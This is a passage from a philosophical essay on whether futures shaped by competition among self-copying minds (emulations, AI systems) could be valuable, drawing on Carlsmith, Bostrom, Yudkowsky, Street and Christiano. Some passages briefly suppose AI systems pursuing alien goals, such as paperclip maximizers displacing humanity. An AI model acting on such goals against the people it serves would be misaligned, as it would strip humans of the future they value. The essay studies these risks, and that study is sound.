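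Carlsmith treats accepting whatever selection favours as the extreme case of a view that unites goodness with power and sees selection as the march of God through the world. He recalls Teilhard's argument that an asteroid couldn't wipe out humanity because God clearly wants us to reach the Omega Point. This argument will persuade only people who already believe in the Omega Point.

Without the theology, the argument rests on the long rise from microbes to minds. Bostrom gives two reasons not to rely on it. One is that only the planets where life produced intelligence have anyone to look back. Suppose life begins on 1,000 planets. In one possible universe it develops intelligence on 990 of them, and in another on just one. Historians on any planet where it did will find the same kind of record, an unbroken climb from simple cells to intelligent beings, so they can't tell from it whether they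 were nearly certain to exist or extremely lucky. Bostrom says that getting round this problem would take a much closer study of the details of our history.

His other reason is that a trend can stop even if it was inevitable up to now. Consciousness grew along with intelligence while evolution was building brains out of neurons. The case of the mindless outsourcers suggests that engineers who could separate a mind's abilities might get the intelligence without the consciousness.

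### A plague and three fish

A cruder reason for accepting the winners is also available: being fitter makes them more worthy of the world's resources. Bostrom thinks few people would defend this openly, but he suspects that something like it lies behind deference to the natural order and the feeling that might makes right. He answers with his example of the plague. If it defeated the mammals, that would prove it was fitter than them, but it wouldn't make the plague better.

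The plague shows that anyone who admires replicators has to admire something about them besides their success. It is less of a problem for Teilhard, who could say that a virus is neither conscious nor loving, so its success would be a detour from where evolution is heading. But his argument would then depend on the trend, and the plague would be evidence that selection doesn't always follow it.

Fitness also depends on a society's rules. Suppose mindless outsourcers grow by 3% a year and eudaemonic agents by 2%. If a government taxes the outsourcers enough to slow their growth to 2.4%, and spends the money raising the eudaemonic agents' growth to 2.6%, selection now favours the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom makes this point when he objects to describing such policies as help for the weak, since a society's institutions partly determine who is strong. A government that wanted to accept whatever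 selection favours could not use that principle to decide whether to introduce the tax. Accepting only what selection would favour without interference would mean excluding the effects of courts and property law too, and without those selection might favour robbers.

People who trust competition often point out that it produced us. In his ForeCast interview, Carlsmith answers them with a story about three sizes of fish. Small fish create a bigger kind of fish, which eats them, so creating it was a mistake from their point of view. The middle-sized fish must then decide whether to create an even bigger kind. It might think that the process has gone well so far, since the process created it. Carlsmith thinks it should be glad that things went this far and refuse to go any further.

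The fish story counts against the argument that competition will keep producing things we value because it produced us. However, every fish could object to being eaten, and if the small fish had prevented it, the middle fish would never have existed. Foragers could have objected to farmers in the same way, and anyone glad that cities and libraries exist may be glad that nobody stopped the farmers. This doesn't show that the middle fish is wrong to object, because its reason is as good as the small fish's was. But the reason is its own, and a bystander who liked big fish wouldn't share it.

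Real successors may not eat their makers, either. Parents usually benefit from children who grow taller than they are. Whether our successors will be more like the big fish or grown-up children is a factual question, and we can't answer it from the story.

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk raised a more practical version of the hope, suggesting that because companies compete by giving people what they want, competition between AI systems might reward goodness too. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people want in proportion to how much they can pay. If humans owned a thousandth of the world's wealth, about a thousandth of its output would go to them. The rest might go to a machine that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips, and their trade could be perfectly efficient without doing any good.

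### Whether clever minds would do what is right

The replicators that win a long competition might work out for themselves what is good. Moral realists believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The winners will have to be extremely intelligent, so they may discover such truths if any exist. Carlsmith's interviewer suggested that, on this view, we might have little to fear from the winners. If there are no such truths and we just care about what we care about, he thought we might have less reason to worry about the fate of the whole universe.

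Carlsmith rejects both halves of this argument. Even if clever minds could see moral truths and felt some motivation to act on them, selection would weaken that motivation wherever acting on it was a disadvantage. He compares this to mathematics, where being right is usually an advantage because good mathematics leads to good science and technology. If mistakes in some branch of mathematics made minds more powerful, enough selection would produce brilliant minds with a blind spot for that branch. Or they might know the right answers but be too weak-willed to act on them.

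Suppose all the competing lineages know that making their workers suffer is wrong, but avoiding that suffering slightly slows a lineage's growth. The few that ignore what they know will eventually take over, even if none of them ever had a false belief about morality.

Some moral knowledge would survive because it was useful. For example, agents who understand why they should keep promises to trading partners may do better business. But the rules for the evolution of cooperation suggest that selection does nothing to preserve concern for those who are unrelated to us, who cannot repay us and whose treatment nobody notices. If morality requires us to help them, competition would be most likely to remove that part of morality.

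The interviewer then suggests that once one winner had taken every star, it could relax, reflect and do good. Carlsmith agrees that this might happen if competition ended before selection had destroyed the motive to do good. A lineage that had only put off acting on its conscience could still act on it, as Ben could still make his happy people, but successors without a conscience would have no reason to. Carlsmith also doubts that owning every star would end competition, because the parts of a single civilization can still compete.

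The other half of the interviewer's suggestion seems weaker. Someone who thinks kindness matters only because she and others care about it can still care about what happens in distant galaxies. People leave money to grandchildren they will never meet, usually without first deciding whether moral truths exist.

### What gives our own values authority

None of these replies shows that our present values deserve to last forever. Carlsmith himself calls human morality incoherent and badly applied. He doesn't want to lock in our current culture or even our biology, and he worries that a civilization that shut down competition would lose the pressure that holds bad institutions to account. In *Can We Change Values?*, a Minds Almost Meeting podcast episode with Agnes Callard, Hanson argues that much of what is in our minds got there hastily and without careful thought, so we should wonder about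 all of it.

Values can change for good reasons. Many of our ancestors condemned lending money at interest. Some of them might have changed their minds if they had seen how a loan lets a young family buy a house, and we could say they had learned something. But lending could also have become accepted simply because moneylenders had more children than everyone else, which wouldn't require anyone to learn anything. Hanson doesn't distinguish these cases in his history of changing values, and a pure replicator future could come about entirely through differences in reproduction.

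A deeper challenge is that our own starting values also come from selection. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. We find it obvious that parents should look after their children, and creatures that found this obvious would probably leave more descendants. A replicator might find it just as obvious that copying is good.

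The philosopher Sharon Street turned this into an argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that selection has enormously influenced what we value, and asks realists how that influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. If they answer that there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes. Careful reflection wouldn't obviously correct our values, because we have to use some of them to judge the others.

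Realists can answer instead that selection led us towards moral truths because knowing them, like having good eyesight, helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Ancestors who judged that they should feed their children did feed them, and the children lived. This explanation works whether or not there was a moral truth for those ancestors to notice. She concludes that nothing is valuable independently of the attitudes of those who value things.

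This suspicion may extend even to values that don't seem to leave anyone with more descendants, such as concern for strangers in distant countries. That concern could be a by-product of sympathy that evolved for the sake of relatives and allies, which is roughly how Yudkowsky explains it, so it too may have come indirectly from selection.

Someone who wanted us to accept replicators might use Street's argument to say that our love of music has no more authority than their love of copying. But if selection gives our values no authority, it gives theirs none either, so the argument can't be a reason to prefer what selection produces next. It does mean we can't prefer our own values just because they strike us as right, since the replicators' values would strike them as right too.

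On Street's view, people still have reasons, which come from what they already care about. A person who cares about music, friendship and the relief of suffering therefore has reason to prefer a future that contains them, whether or not the replicators agree. She may be wrong about what those commitments imply or what a replicator's life would be like, and learning more might change her mind. Some philosophers would also give evolution a role in defining what her values really are. If they are right, she might have more reason to approve of the replicators than she thinks.

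## What an idealized judge could endorse in a replicator future

There are several ways to idealize a judge of replicator futures, and they may lead to different verdicts. Each has to correct the judge's mistakes and still produce an answer that is recognizably hers.

### Three idealized judges

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed testing moral claims by asking how an ideal observer would react. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal stake, stays calm, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define what is right by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right.

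Such an observer would know whether replicators were conscious and would feel no special loyalty to humans. But knowledge and calm don't make anyone care about happiness, so the observer's concern for it has to come from being otherwise normal, which presumably means being like a normal human. A normal replicator who gained the observer's other traits might know the same facts and care only about how many copies there were.

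The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different test in *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989). Something is a value, roughly, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't crave it doesn't value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully as possible. So a judge would have to imagine a replicator's whole working day and then ask whether she wanted to want such days to exist. Lewis also asked who "we" are in his definition, which matters a great deal if our descendants stop resembling us.

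In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a procedure that a very powerful AI could use to work out what humanity would want it to do. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred will see that in some sense he wants box B. Under the full proposal, the AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only on wishes that enough of these improved people share.

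Fred also wants to kill Steve, and says this is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred outgrew his hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred really wants.

Yudkowsky trusts such a procedure less the further it goes from the real Fred, a distance he measures by how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He therefore wants the procedure to accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes.

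Under the same rule, if our wiser selves would probably love a universe full of replicators for reasons that make no sense to us, we still shouldn't set out to build one. But if they would probably be horrified by it, we should try to prevent it even if we can't follow their reasons.

### How the procedure affects the answer

Idealization is easy when someone only has a fact wrong. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens. If he knew, he would stop worrying about its happiness without changing his values. Someone who admires a replicator civilization because she wrongly thinks its members are conscious is making the same mistake.

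Facts alone won't resolve most of our uncertainty about what to value. A paperclip maximizer might have one goal written into its code, so more knowledge would only help it make paperclips. People instead have many desires, habits and intuitions, and an idealizing procedure has to decide which of these win when they conflict. For example, if someone knows that saving a great library will cost a thousand lives and still can't choose, learning the name of every book in it won't help her.

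The order in which she learns things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her idealized self would have read it. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she will think it would have brainwashed her. Similarly, an emulation might leave a superorganism after a long stay convinced that nothing matters except making more copies of herself, and it would be hard to say whether she had learned something or lost something.

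Carlsmith gives an extreme version of the problem with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something ordinary Joe has no concepts for. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, but when asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. Ordinary Joe could make a field of happy puppies instead, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculous mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the same changes, but he has to decide now whether galaxy Joe has seen something wonderful or gone badly wrong.

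Letting a person choose her own idealization procedure may not work, because she may have no settled preference among procedures. If she does have one, it will be immune from criticism while everything else she cares about is open to revision. Using the procedure her idealized self would choose is circular, and this requirement rules out very few procedures. Carlsmith points out that anyone who could brainwash her into loving paperclips could also make her approve of the brainwashing.

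Adding more reflection doesn't obviously help. If ten copies of Joe think for a thousand years, he can ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a second team to check the first. A large enough debate could even reproduce the problem it was supposed to judge. If the procedure gives more weight to the copies that persuade the most others, it selects for persuasiveness, and the winning copies may not be wise.

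Forethought gives a reason to expect reflection to drive people's values apart. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Our values may look similar because we haven't reflected very much. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge grid of cells, switching on and off by simple rules, will end up with every cell off. It isn't obvious that the hunter-gatherer's wishes contain any hint of the scientist's.

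These difficulties don't make every verdict equally good. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much those versions disagreed about other things. He treats them as advisers, and thinks no fact about what he would become obliges him to obey them. One friend was upset that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could simply reject that self.

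A commenter on the essay added that the value of further reflection depends on how unsure someone already is. A long process of reflection poses little risk to a person who has no idea what she cares about, but it might lead someone who is certain that misery is bad to abandon that belief. A sensible judge of replicators could therefore look for verdicts that hold up under many ways of reflecting, and treat the rest as open.

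### Four replicator futures

The judge also needs some idea of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is having more pleasure than pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists think it is getting what you want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Forethought observes that these views mostly agree today, since things like good health help with nearly everything. They disagree when someone pursues what one of them values to an extreme. For example, the most pleasant possible life might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires.

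Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* gives examples of how losing a single human value, such as boredom, could ruin a whole future. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay its single best experience until the end of time. A mind that liked the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything, might spend eternity enjoying that feeling without discovering anything. A mind that didn't value experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy.

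One reason to expect this, as Carlsmith explains in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, is that traits that usually go together can stop doing so under heavy optimization, as height and skill at basketball do. In an ordinary town, for instance, a larger population usually means more total happiness, because most people are glad to be alive. But an agent that tries to fit as many people as possible into each kilowatt will soon have a reason to remove their happiness, because it uses electricity.

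Carlsmith also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that each of Yudkowsky's examples of a small difference removes a whole component of human value. A future that kept all the components in slightly altered proportions might be fine. That is a good reason not to panic about every change in our descendants' tastes, but it does little to defend pure replicators, which have dropped nearly all the components.

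Replicator futures could contain enormously different things. The table compares four of them with an empty universe, assuming that a good life makes the world better just by existing. People who see nothing good in creating happy people wouldn't rank any of the four above an empty universe.

| Who lives there | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list | *Value is Fragile* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
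| Unconscious replicators | Equal | Equal, unless unconscious wants count | Equal, or slightly better | Equal |
| Conscious workers who feel neither good nor bad | Equal | Possibly better | Better, unless goods require enjoyment | Little or no better |
| Contented workers who cooperate and investigate | Better | Better | Better | Better only if their lives keep changing |
| Workers who mostly suffer | Worse | Worse, unless they don't mind | Probably worse | Not discussed |

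A hedonist would see no value in a world of unconscious replicators, and most other people would probably agree, though perhaps for different reasons. If a machine's wants counted even without any experience, filling space with simple programs that wanted the sky to be dark would make a very good future. That seems absurd enough to be a reason for requiring consciousness. An objective-list theorist might think that a vast body of knowledge has value even if nobody is aware of it. Yudkowsky thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist, although he admits that consciousness still confuses him and he isn't sure that such a future is possible. Carlsmith knows people who tie moral importance much less closely to consciousness.

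The second future is harder to judge. A hedonist still counts it as zero, since its workers feel neither good nor bad. A desire-satisfaction theorist cares how many of the workers' desires are fulfilled, and pure replicators are hard to satisfy. Each lineage wants as many copies as possible, but once a planet is full, one lineage can gain a place only if another loses it, so the population as a whole can't become more satisfied. People who want music and friends don't have this problem, because one person's friendship needn't prevent another's. An objective-list theorist can count the workers' knowledge and achievements as good for them. But some people think achievements are good for a person only if she takes some pleasure in them, and they would side with the hedonist.

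The contented workers are the best case for a replicator future, and on most views of welfare it would be much better than nothing. An objective-list theorist would value the workers' knowledge and achievement. A desire-satisfaction theorist would count it in the future's favor that the workers want contentment and have it, but might worry that somebody had shaped their desires to fit the job. The future passes two of Yudkowsky's tests, because the workers' discoveries are real and they enjoy making them. It would fail his third, that their lives keep changing, if a million copies had the same pleasant hour forever.

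Carlsmith points out that several of his own friends would disagree with Yudkowsky here, since they sincerely favour futures of endlessly repeated bliss, or of bliss inside a simulation cut off from everything outside. If they still held those views after reflecting, Yudkowsky would find their ideal universe almost as empty as one full of paperclips. So even judges who start out human could disagree widely about contented replicators.

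Hardly any judge would rank the fourth future above an empty universe, but it could still contain something worth keeping. Two workers in a miserable place might be loyal to each other, and an objective-list theorist can value that while wishing that neither had existed. A pure replicator in agony might not want it to stop. If getting what you want is all that matters, her life might be going well, which many people would take as an objection to that view. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* doesn't help with such a world, because it is about how a future could lose all its value, and suffering could make a future worse than one with no value.

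Choosing a replicator future shows stronger approval than ranking it above an empty universe. Each of these judges would choose the contented workers over the suffering ones. But a hedonist would choose minds built for joy over both, if that were an option, and Yudkowsky would choose a future that inherited our values in detail. He would be happy even with strange beings who enjoyed pleasures he couldn't imagine and pursued aims he couldn't understand. However, he doesn't expect such beings to appear unless someone who values that kind of future brings it about.

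### Worth in things kept as a means

Cooperation and curiosity would survive among pure replicators only because they led to more copies. An outside judge could still value these traits for their own sake, even if the replicators valued them only as a means. A nightingale sings to attract a mate and keep rivals away, but someone walking by can love the song without caring whether it helps the bird breed.

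Whether the motive matters depends on the trait. A pleasant feeling is just as pleasant if an owner installed it to raise output, so a hedonist can ignore the reason for it. Knowledge is much the same. If Ada proves a theorem because she needs a better engine, the theorem is still true and she still understands it. Friendship is different, since someone who visits you when you're sick only for as long as they benefit isn't really your friend.

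Selection may have preserved parental love because it leaves more surviving children, but a father who sits up with a sick child is usually thinking about the child. We don't think this history makes his love fake. The agent's own reason is what matters, and selection only explains how the agent came to have it. So if competition happened to favour emulations who really loved their colleagues, their love would be as good as ours, though they wouldn't strictly be pure replicators.

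The strict definition therefore matters. A world of agents with many appetites that all happen to serve replication could contain love, play and delight in discovery, while a world of agents that want only copies could contain things resembling these, along with whatever pleasure was useful. Much of the hope for a tolerable replicator future applies only to the first kind of world.

Motive affects how much of a good thing gets made, even where it doesn't affect quality. Forethought compares Alice, who loves owning books, with Bob, who buys books because being well read is useful to him. Both will have good books, but Alice will have far more, including many she never reads. Similarly, a replicator would learn whatever helped her build engines and then stop. If you most valued knowledge of extinct animals, you might find almost none of it in a civilization that knew everything about engines.

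Efficient replicators would also explore only as much as helped them copy themselves. A judge who loves novelty can admire whatever new things they try, but she shouldn't expect them to try things for her benefit.

### Whose reflection counts

Idealizing the values of a replicator like Ada wouldn't change her approval of her own world. More facts would help her make copies, and more careful thought would remove mistakes from her plans, but she has no other values that could lead her to reject the goal. Carlsmith's difficulties come from trying to make muddled human wishes consistent. A pure replicator's values are already consistent, so they are easier to idealize than ours.

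If we counted everyone's reflection, ours and the replicators', someone would have to decide how to count it, and giving each individual one vote would let the replicators decide the outcome. If ten billion humans voted against a replicator future and ten trillion replicators voted for it, the replicators would win by a thousand to one. They would have those votes only because they had copied themselves so often, so the vote would mostly measure the success at copying that we were trying to judge.

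On the view Carlsmith examines, as on Street's, a replicator future could be good relative to Ada and bad relative to you, and each of you would have to act on your own reasons. If a drug makes people glad they took it, a couple can't settle whether to take it by predicting that they will be glad.

Yudkowsky adds that we can't really avoid taking sides. He argues that people who think it narrow-minded to want the future to reflect human values, and would rather let it go its own way, are themselves acting on a human value. Their generosity towards strange minds is something a paperclip maximizer doesn't share. We can only call a change an improvement by a standard that we hold. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us which humans to consult. Yudkowsky's own procedure consults all of them.

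Carlsmith worries that this reasoning also applies among humans. If small differences in values ruin a future, then other people's idealized values may ruin it too, and so may your own after you have read a few more books. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that each person should trust only herself as she is at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks that, by his own values, many humans would do far better than paperclips. But he thinks anyone who rules out replicators on these grounds needs to explain why the same grounds don't rule out other people's values.

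One explanation is that a judge needn't demand an exact match. People who disagree about whether endless bliss would be boring can still agree that endless agony would be terrible, and a test that most humans agree on can exclude the suffering workers without excluding the neighbours. Such a test would be much less useful for judging the contented workers, because human judges disagree about them.

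Even if replicators are left off the jury, their suffering, if they can suffer, counts in the verdict whatever they think of it, just as a parent weighs a toddler's pain without asking the toddler to set the standard. Replicators are also the best witnesses to what their lives are like. A judge who wants to know whether their work hurts should ask them, as long as she can check that nobody designed them to give a reassuring answer.

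### How much worth could arise by accident

In a world of pure replicators, nobody would try to make anything good except as a way to make more copies. Carlsmith assumes in his talk that good futures need some powerful agents who care about good things, though he says this isn't obvious. Yudkowsky is more confident, and thinks a worthwhile universe will exist only if something that values it acts to create it.

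Forethought discusses some encouraging exceptions. Flight evolved several times without any animal aiming at it, because flying helped animals reproduce. Sailors who care only about their wages can still bring a ship to the right island if they are paid for doing their jobs. Replicators would need knowledge and great feats of engineering, so a judge who values those for their own sake would get some of what she wants. But if the very best futures are rare among the possibilities, Forethought thinks agents would reach them this way only by an extraordinary coincidence.

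In the 2013 post where he argued that selection favours patience, Christiano also suspected that people who set out to do good with their resources create many times more value than people with other aims. He thought altruists might be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. He called this mostly "vague hand-waving", and it rests on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

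Christiano's first reason was that selfish people won't create as many new people as they could, and an empty universe isn't a happy one. This doesn't apply to replicators, who would fill every place they could reach. His second reason, that nobody in such a world would make sure new minds enjoyed their lives, does apply. The world might fill up with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival and never feel joy. Christiano saw no reason why this wouldn't happen, unless some law of nature made productive people happy, which he thought implausible.

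A simple formula shows how strong his claim is. Let *s* be the share of resources that people use to do good, and let *k* be how many times more value those resources produce than the same amount used for other things. If ordinary use produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources, then

total value = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 1% and *k* at 1,000, the altruists produce 10 units and everyone else produces 0.99, so the altruists account for about 91% of the total. A world with no altruists produces 1 unit out of a possible 1,000.

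| How many times more value deliberate effort produces | Share of total value that comes from altruists with 1% of resources | What a world with no altruists keeps, compared with full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1/2 |
| 10 | 9% | 1/10 |
| 100 | 50% | 1/100 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1/1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 1/1,000,000 |

Altruists with 1% of the resources produce most of the value only if the ratio is more than 99. Christiano argues that it can't be below 1, because altruists who found that some other way of life did more good could switch to it. But the ratio could still be far below 99, and where it falls depends on what the judge cares about.

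A hedonist might compare a contented worker with a mind designed for joy. Suppose the worker spends 1% of her computing power on feeling content and the rest on her job, while the designed mind spends half of its computing power on feeling. The hedonist would then count 50 times as much value in the designed mind for the same total computing power, or 1,000 times as much if its feelings were also 20 times as good for the computing they used. The gap would be much smaller if the abilities the worker needed for her job also made her content without extra computing.

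Someone who cares about achievement could get a very different number. Replicators spend nearly everything on building, exploring and organizing, so if that is what you admire, deliberate effort might only double the value. Christiano says he knows several people who think productive people are valuable just for being productive, though he finds it hard to sympathize with their ethics. For them the ratio could be close to 1, meaning a replicator future would lose almost no value.

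It also matters who is making the effort. Christiano guessed that if people bargained successfully over the far future, the result would be perhaps 10 times worse by his standards than if his own values had decided everything, and probably not 1,000 times worse, so he was fairly relaxed about other humans. Someone who thinks value is as fragile as Yudkowsky does might expect small differences in aims to cause a much bigger loss, and so expect most well-meant efforts to fall short of what she values too.

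If full effort could produce as much good as a hundred billion billion happy lives, a replicator world that produced a thousandth of that would contain as much good as a hundred million billion happy lives, roughly a million times the number of humans who have lived so far. A judge could sincerely call such a world far better than an empty universe and also a loss of 99.9% of what was possible.

All of these figures depend on ordinary use of resources doing at least a little good. If the workers mostly suffer, the 1 in the formula becomes a negative number. With *k* at 1,000 and altruists holding 1% of the resources, the altruists produce a value of 10. Suffering of about −10 per unit of resources among everyone else would cancel that, even though it is only about a hundredth as intense as the joy the altruists create. A world of pure replicators would have no altruists, so nothing would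 offset the suffering.

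## Whether this is the lowest point, and what it would be worth paying to avoid it

A universe of miserable replicators would be worse than an empty one, but the future could also go badly without competition. A single agent might fill space with one trivial product, such as paperclips. Rulers who want others to suffer might take over, or a tyranny with ordinary human values might make itself permanent. These alternatives affect how much it is worth giving up to avoid the replicators, because some ways of stopping competition would make tyranny or cruel rule more likely.

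### Comparing bad futures

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi sorts bad futures by their causes. There might be nobody left, humans might pursue bad goals, other agents such as AI systems might pursue bad goals, or competition might produce a future that nobody chose. These causes don't determine how bad the result is. Humans pursuing bad goals could create a brutal dictatorship, but he says they could also live in a democracy that votes for something bad.

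The table compares four futures with an empty universe. As before, it assumes that a good life makes the world better just by existing.

| Future | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trivial product | Equal | Equal, or better if its maker's wants count | Equal, or slightly better |
| Pure replicators | Anywhere from worse to better | Anywhere from worse to better | Anywhere from worse to better |
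| Rulers who want others to suffer | Worse, unless their pleasure outweighs the pain | Worse, unless satisfied rulers greatly outnumber victims | Worse |
| Permanent tyranny with human-like values | Better if most people enjoy their lives | Better if most people get much of what they want | Better only if other goods make up for lost freedom |

A universe of paperclips would contain almost as little experience as an empty one. Its maker might use conscious workers during construction, but would eventually want to turn their atoms into paperclips too. Replicators would never finish, since there is always another copy to make or maintain. If they feel anything, they would go on feeling it, so their future could be much better or much worse than a universe of paperclips.

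Someone's preference between those two can depend on how she weighs suffering. Suppose she thinks the replicators are equally likely to be mildly happy (which she scores as 1) or mildly miserable (−1). The average is 0, the same as for paperclips. If she thinks suffering matters twice as much as happiness, the average falls to −0.5 and she prefers the paperclips. If she also admires great feats of engineering, she might prefer the replicators instead.

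The choice between replicators and a human tyranny can depend on whether the number of beings matters. Suppose a tyranny keeps 10 billion people on Earth, each with a welfare of 5, while a replicator future has 10 trillion contented workers, each with a welfare of 1. The replicators have 200 times as much welfare in total, but the people under the tyranny are better off on average. Someone who wants friendship, music and novelty to survive together might also choose the tyranny, if it allowed them.

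Rulers who want others to suffer come last on almost every view, though adding up pleasure and pain can sometimes rank them higher. If 1,000 spectators each get 1 unit of pleasure from watching a victim suffer 100 units of pain, the total is 900 units above zero. Many people would take this as a reason to leave cruel pleasures out of the total. Rulers who wanted as much suffering as possible would also use their resources to make more victims, so the total would soon be negative.

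### Distance from our values

A mind that shares most of our values can produce a worse future than one that shares none of them, because an agent can differ from us either by not caring about something we value or by wanting its opposite. Suppose a judge cares about happiness, friendship, knowledge, beauty and novelty. A paperclip maximizer cares about none of them. A cruel collector cares about the last four as much as she does, but wants other people to be miserable. She would be right to prefer a universe of paperclips to the collector's universe of fine libraries and torture chambers.

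An agent that doesn't care how anyone feels causes suffering only when suffering is useful to it. If a pure replicator captured its enemies, it would probably delete them and reuse their hardware. A human ruler might think his enemies deserved to suffer forever, and emulation could let him punish them for as long as he stayed in power. The same ruler might also love his children and be moved by music. Human-like values could therefore lead to much better futures than replicators probably would, but also to some much worse ones.

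The calculation about altruists gives a sense of how much worse a future with sadists could be. If people who set out to do good produce 1,000 times as much value as an ordinary use of resources, people who set out to cause misery might be just as effective. Sadists with 1% of the universe's resources would then cause ten times as much suffering as a whole universe of mildly miserable replicators. Selection wouldn't need to favour sadists, since they could gain power through a coup, a war or a mistake in designing an AI system.

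Assadi points out that a future can be a catastrophe without being worse than nothing, if it falls drastically short of what was possible. If the best future is worth 1,000, contented replicators at 1 lose 99.9% of that value, paperclips at 0 lose 100%, and mildly miserable replicators at −1 lose 100.1%. These losses are nearly the same for someone deciding how hard to work for the best future. A universe of deliberate torture, at −1,000, would lose 200%. Someone might therefore accept a fairly high risk of paperclips to avoid replicators, but only a much lower risk of torture.

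### A tax on outsourcing

Bostrom considers two ways to save eudaemonic agents. One is to stop ruthless competitors from arising. Checking copies for errors wouldn't be enough, because new kinds of mind could also appear when emulations combined modules, gained abilities or grew up. Preventing this might require a society to ban experiments and never reorganize, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late if a few people already had the wrong preferences.

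The other way is to change which agents do well. Bostrom thinks a ban on outsourcing would be costly, since by assumption outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many things. He prefers to tax it and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Suppose an emulation saves 50 a year by outsourcing her arithmetic and 5 by outsourcing her personal decisions. A ban would cost her the full 55. With a tax of 10 on each, she would still outsource her arithmetic but make her own decisions. The government could spend that 10 on emulations that kept their minds whole.

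Bostrom wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible in total, not to get rid of every other kind of agent. A smaller share of a bigger economy can give them more. If they own all of an economy of 100, and unconscious robots expand it to 1,000 and keep 600, the eudaemonic agents end up with 400.

People who wanted eudaemonic agents to survive might not pay for their survival voluntarily. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay $100 to ensure that music still exists in the distant future, and this would cost $50 million. Together they are willing to pay more than the cost, but each knows that her own $100 makes almost no difference, so she spends it on something else. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and governments usually solve such problems with taxes.

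One country couldn't do this alone for long. If it taxed its most efficient workers, its economy would grow more slowly than that of a neighbour that didn't, and selection would favour the neighbour. Suppose two emulation economies start with 99% and 1% of the world's wealth. The smaller one doubles every month, and the larger one's policies make it grow 5% more slowly. By the earlier formula, the smaller economy would hold 99% of the wealth in about 22 years. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might drop its policies long before then.

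Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he describes it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A world government wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within reach. Instead of a government, a singleton could be an alliance, an AI system that people hardly noticed, or a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, giving everybody else a reason to join. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that our descendants will eventually form one.

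A singleton that spread across space would have to keep distant colonists loyal. Bostrom suggests giving them a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that they pass this desire on and make their checks stricter as technology improves. With a constant failure rate, the desire would eventually disappear, like the concern for happy people among Ben's successors. But if the risk started at one in a thousand and better checks halved it each generation, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. The desire could therefore last if copying became safer quickly enough. The singleton could also postpone settling space until it had this technology.

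### Three conditions and a multiplication

Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an unchosen future. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Countries might form one by agreement, or one country might conquer the rest. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of the world economy grew from about 1% to about 15%. If a similar surge took a country's share from 15% to nearly 100%, the others might not be able to resist. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, most of the future could still go to whatever won the competition afterwards.

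Another condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers agree to hold back. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and the fishers enforced the system themselves.

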